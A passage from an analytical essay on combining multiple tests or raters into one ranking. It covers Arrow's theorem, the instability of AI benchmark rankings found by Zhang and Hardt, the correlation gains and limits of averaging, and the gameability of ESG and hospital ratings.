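| Model A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| Model B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| Model C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B now wins, although A and B are in the same order on every test as before, and C is not first on any test. A developer could exploit this by submitting a weak model to lower a rival's ranking.

Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining tests can meet all of the theorem's conditions in every case, but this does not make every combined rating arbitrary. When the tests mostly agree, a sensible method may never violate any of them, and if one model dominates another, the tests do not conflict over which is better.

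The theorem also covers only rankings, which don't show how far apart the models are. An average of scores with fixed weights can meet versions of all four conditions, because the order of X and Y then depends only on their own scores. But somebody has to decide how many points on one test equal a point on another. Many ratings, including Medicare's stars and Berg and colleagues' calculations, standardise each measure by its spread. Adding another hospital or company then changes the spread and can reverse the order of two others.

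Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied seven AI benchmarks that average scores and eleven that merge rankings. They altered tasks in the first group in ways that should not affect which model is better, and added or removed other models in the second. The more the model rankings differed from task to task, the more these changes disturbed a benchmark's overall ranking.

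In the example of X and Y, suppose a stricter marking scheme halves both models' scores for facts, X's from 40 to 20 and Y's from 60 to 30. Y is still better on facts, but X now has the higher equally weighted average, 53.3 to 51.7, because halving the scores has the same effect as halving the weight on facts.

The finding creates a dilemma for anyone building an index. If the tests rank the models alike, the overall ranking is stable, but a single test would have ranked them nearly as well. Tests that disagree add information but make the overall ranking more sensitive to arbitrary choices.

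### When averaging helps

Averaging works best when raters are trying to measure the same quality and make independent errors. If the scores of six such raters correlate at 0.54 with one another, each rater's scores correlate at 0.73 with that quality, and the average of all six correlates at 0.94 with it. The ESG ratings show some sign of this, since raters agreed more about a company's environmental record as a whole than about its water use (0.53 compared with 0.36).

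Shared mistakes reduce the benefit of averaging, as they do with ensembles of reward models. If 0.14 of the 0.54 correlation between raters came from errors that all six make, perhaps because they rely on the same misleading company reports, the average would have a correlation of only 0.81 with the true quality. Berg and colleagues also warn that averaging indicators from different raters may not remove the disagreement properly, because the rater effect makes the errors non-random.

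When raters have different aims, an average of their scores may serve nobody well. An average of the Forbes and Lown scores would favour hospitals with fairly good results and fairly good community work. A patient who needs surgery and a city council that wants more charity care would both do better with the separate scores. Berg and colleagues suggest that investors get the indicators from several raters and apply their own scope and weights. Badr and colleagues would rather have one website that collects and explains the hospital ratings than a single unified rating.

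A single official rating would also be easier to game. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because that would fix in place an imperfect measure, which companies could then manipulate. When six raters measure different things, a company gains less by gaming one of them. But their disagreement also weakens the reward for honest improvement, because a company that cuts its water use may improve its rating with only one of the six.
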